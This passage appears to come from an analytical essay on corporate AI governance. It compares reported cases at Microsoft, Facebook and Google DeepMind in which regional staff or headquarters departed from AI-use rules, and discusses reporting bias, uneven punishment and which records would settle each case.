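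| | Central rule | What regional staff did | Where the departure probably began | Weakest part of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Israel | No mass surveillance of citizens | Allegedly kept quiet about a customer's use | Possibly at headquarters in 2021; any concealment in Israel | What headquarters knew about the data |
| Bing in India | Joint safety review before release | Nothing that reports describe | With the Microsoft team that ran Bing | Who approved the use of GPT-4 |
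| Facebook in India | Hate-speech rules | A senior executive argued against applying them | In India, with headquarters' acceptance | How much her objection counted |
| Google DeepMind | Limits on weapons and surveillance, until 2025 | Some staff pressed for stricter limits | At headquarters, which loosened its own rule | How many London staff agreed |

None of these reports establishes that a regional unit broke an AI rule on its own while headquarters was trying to enforce it. The Israeli office may have come closest. The hypothetical country manager who hides a surveillance contract from headquarters in California illustrates the agency problem fairly, but in the one real case that resembles this example, the customer had reportedly met the chief executive first.

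Reported cases may overstate how often headquarters is to blame. Journalists who cover AI developers find most of their sources among current and former headquarters staff, and the employee who told McCauley about India had access to a director. Disputes at headquarters also lead to lawsuits, which produce testimony. An unauthorised launch by a six-person office in a country where no foreign newspaper has a technology reporter would probably never become public.

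The consequences also did not closely match responsibility. Haimovich lost his job after an inquiry into conduct that partly predated him, while reports on the Bing test do not name anyone at Microsoft who lost a job over it. Country managers who compare the two cases may conclude that headquarters punishes a breach according to who committed it. Tyler's work on fair procedure suggests that this would make them less willing to follow the next rule.

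A few documents would settle most of the doubt in each case. For Bing, they are the records showing who switched GPT-4 on for Indian users and whether that person knew the safety board had not approved it. For Israel, they are the records of what Unit 8200 told Microsoft's headquarters in 2021 about the data it wanted to store, what the first reviewers asked local staff, and what answers they received. Microsoft presumably holds all of these.
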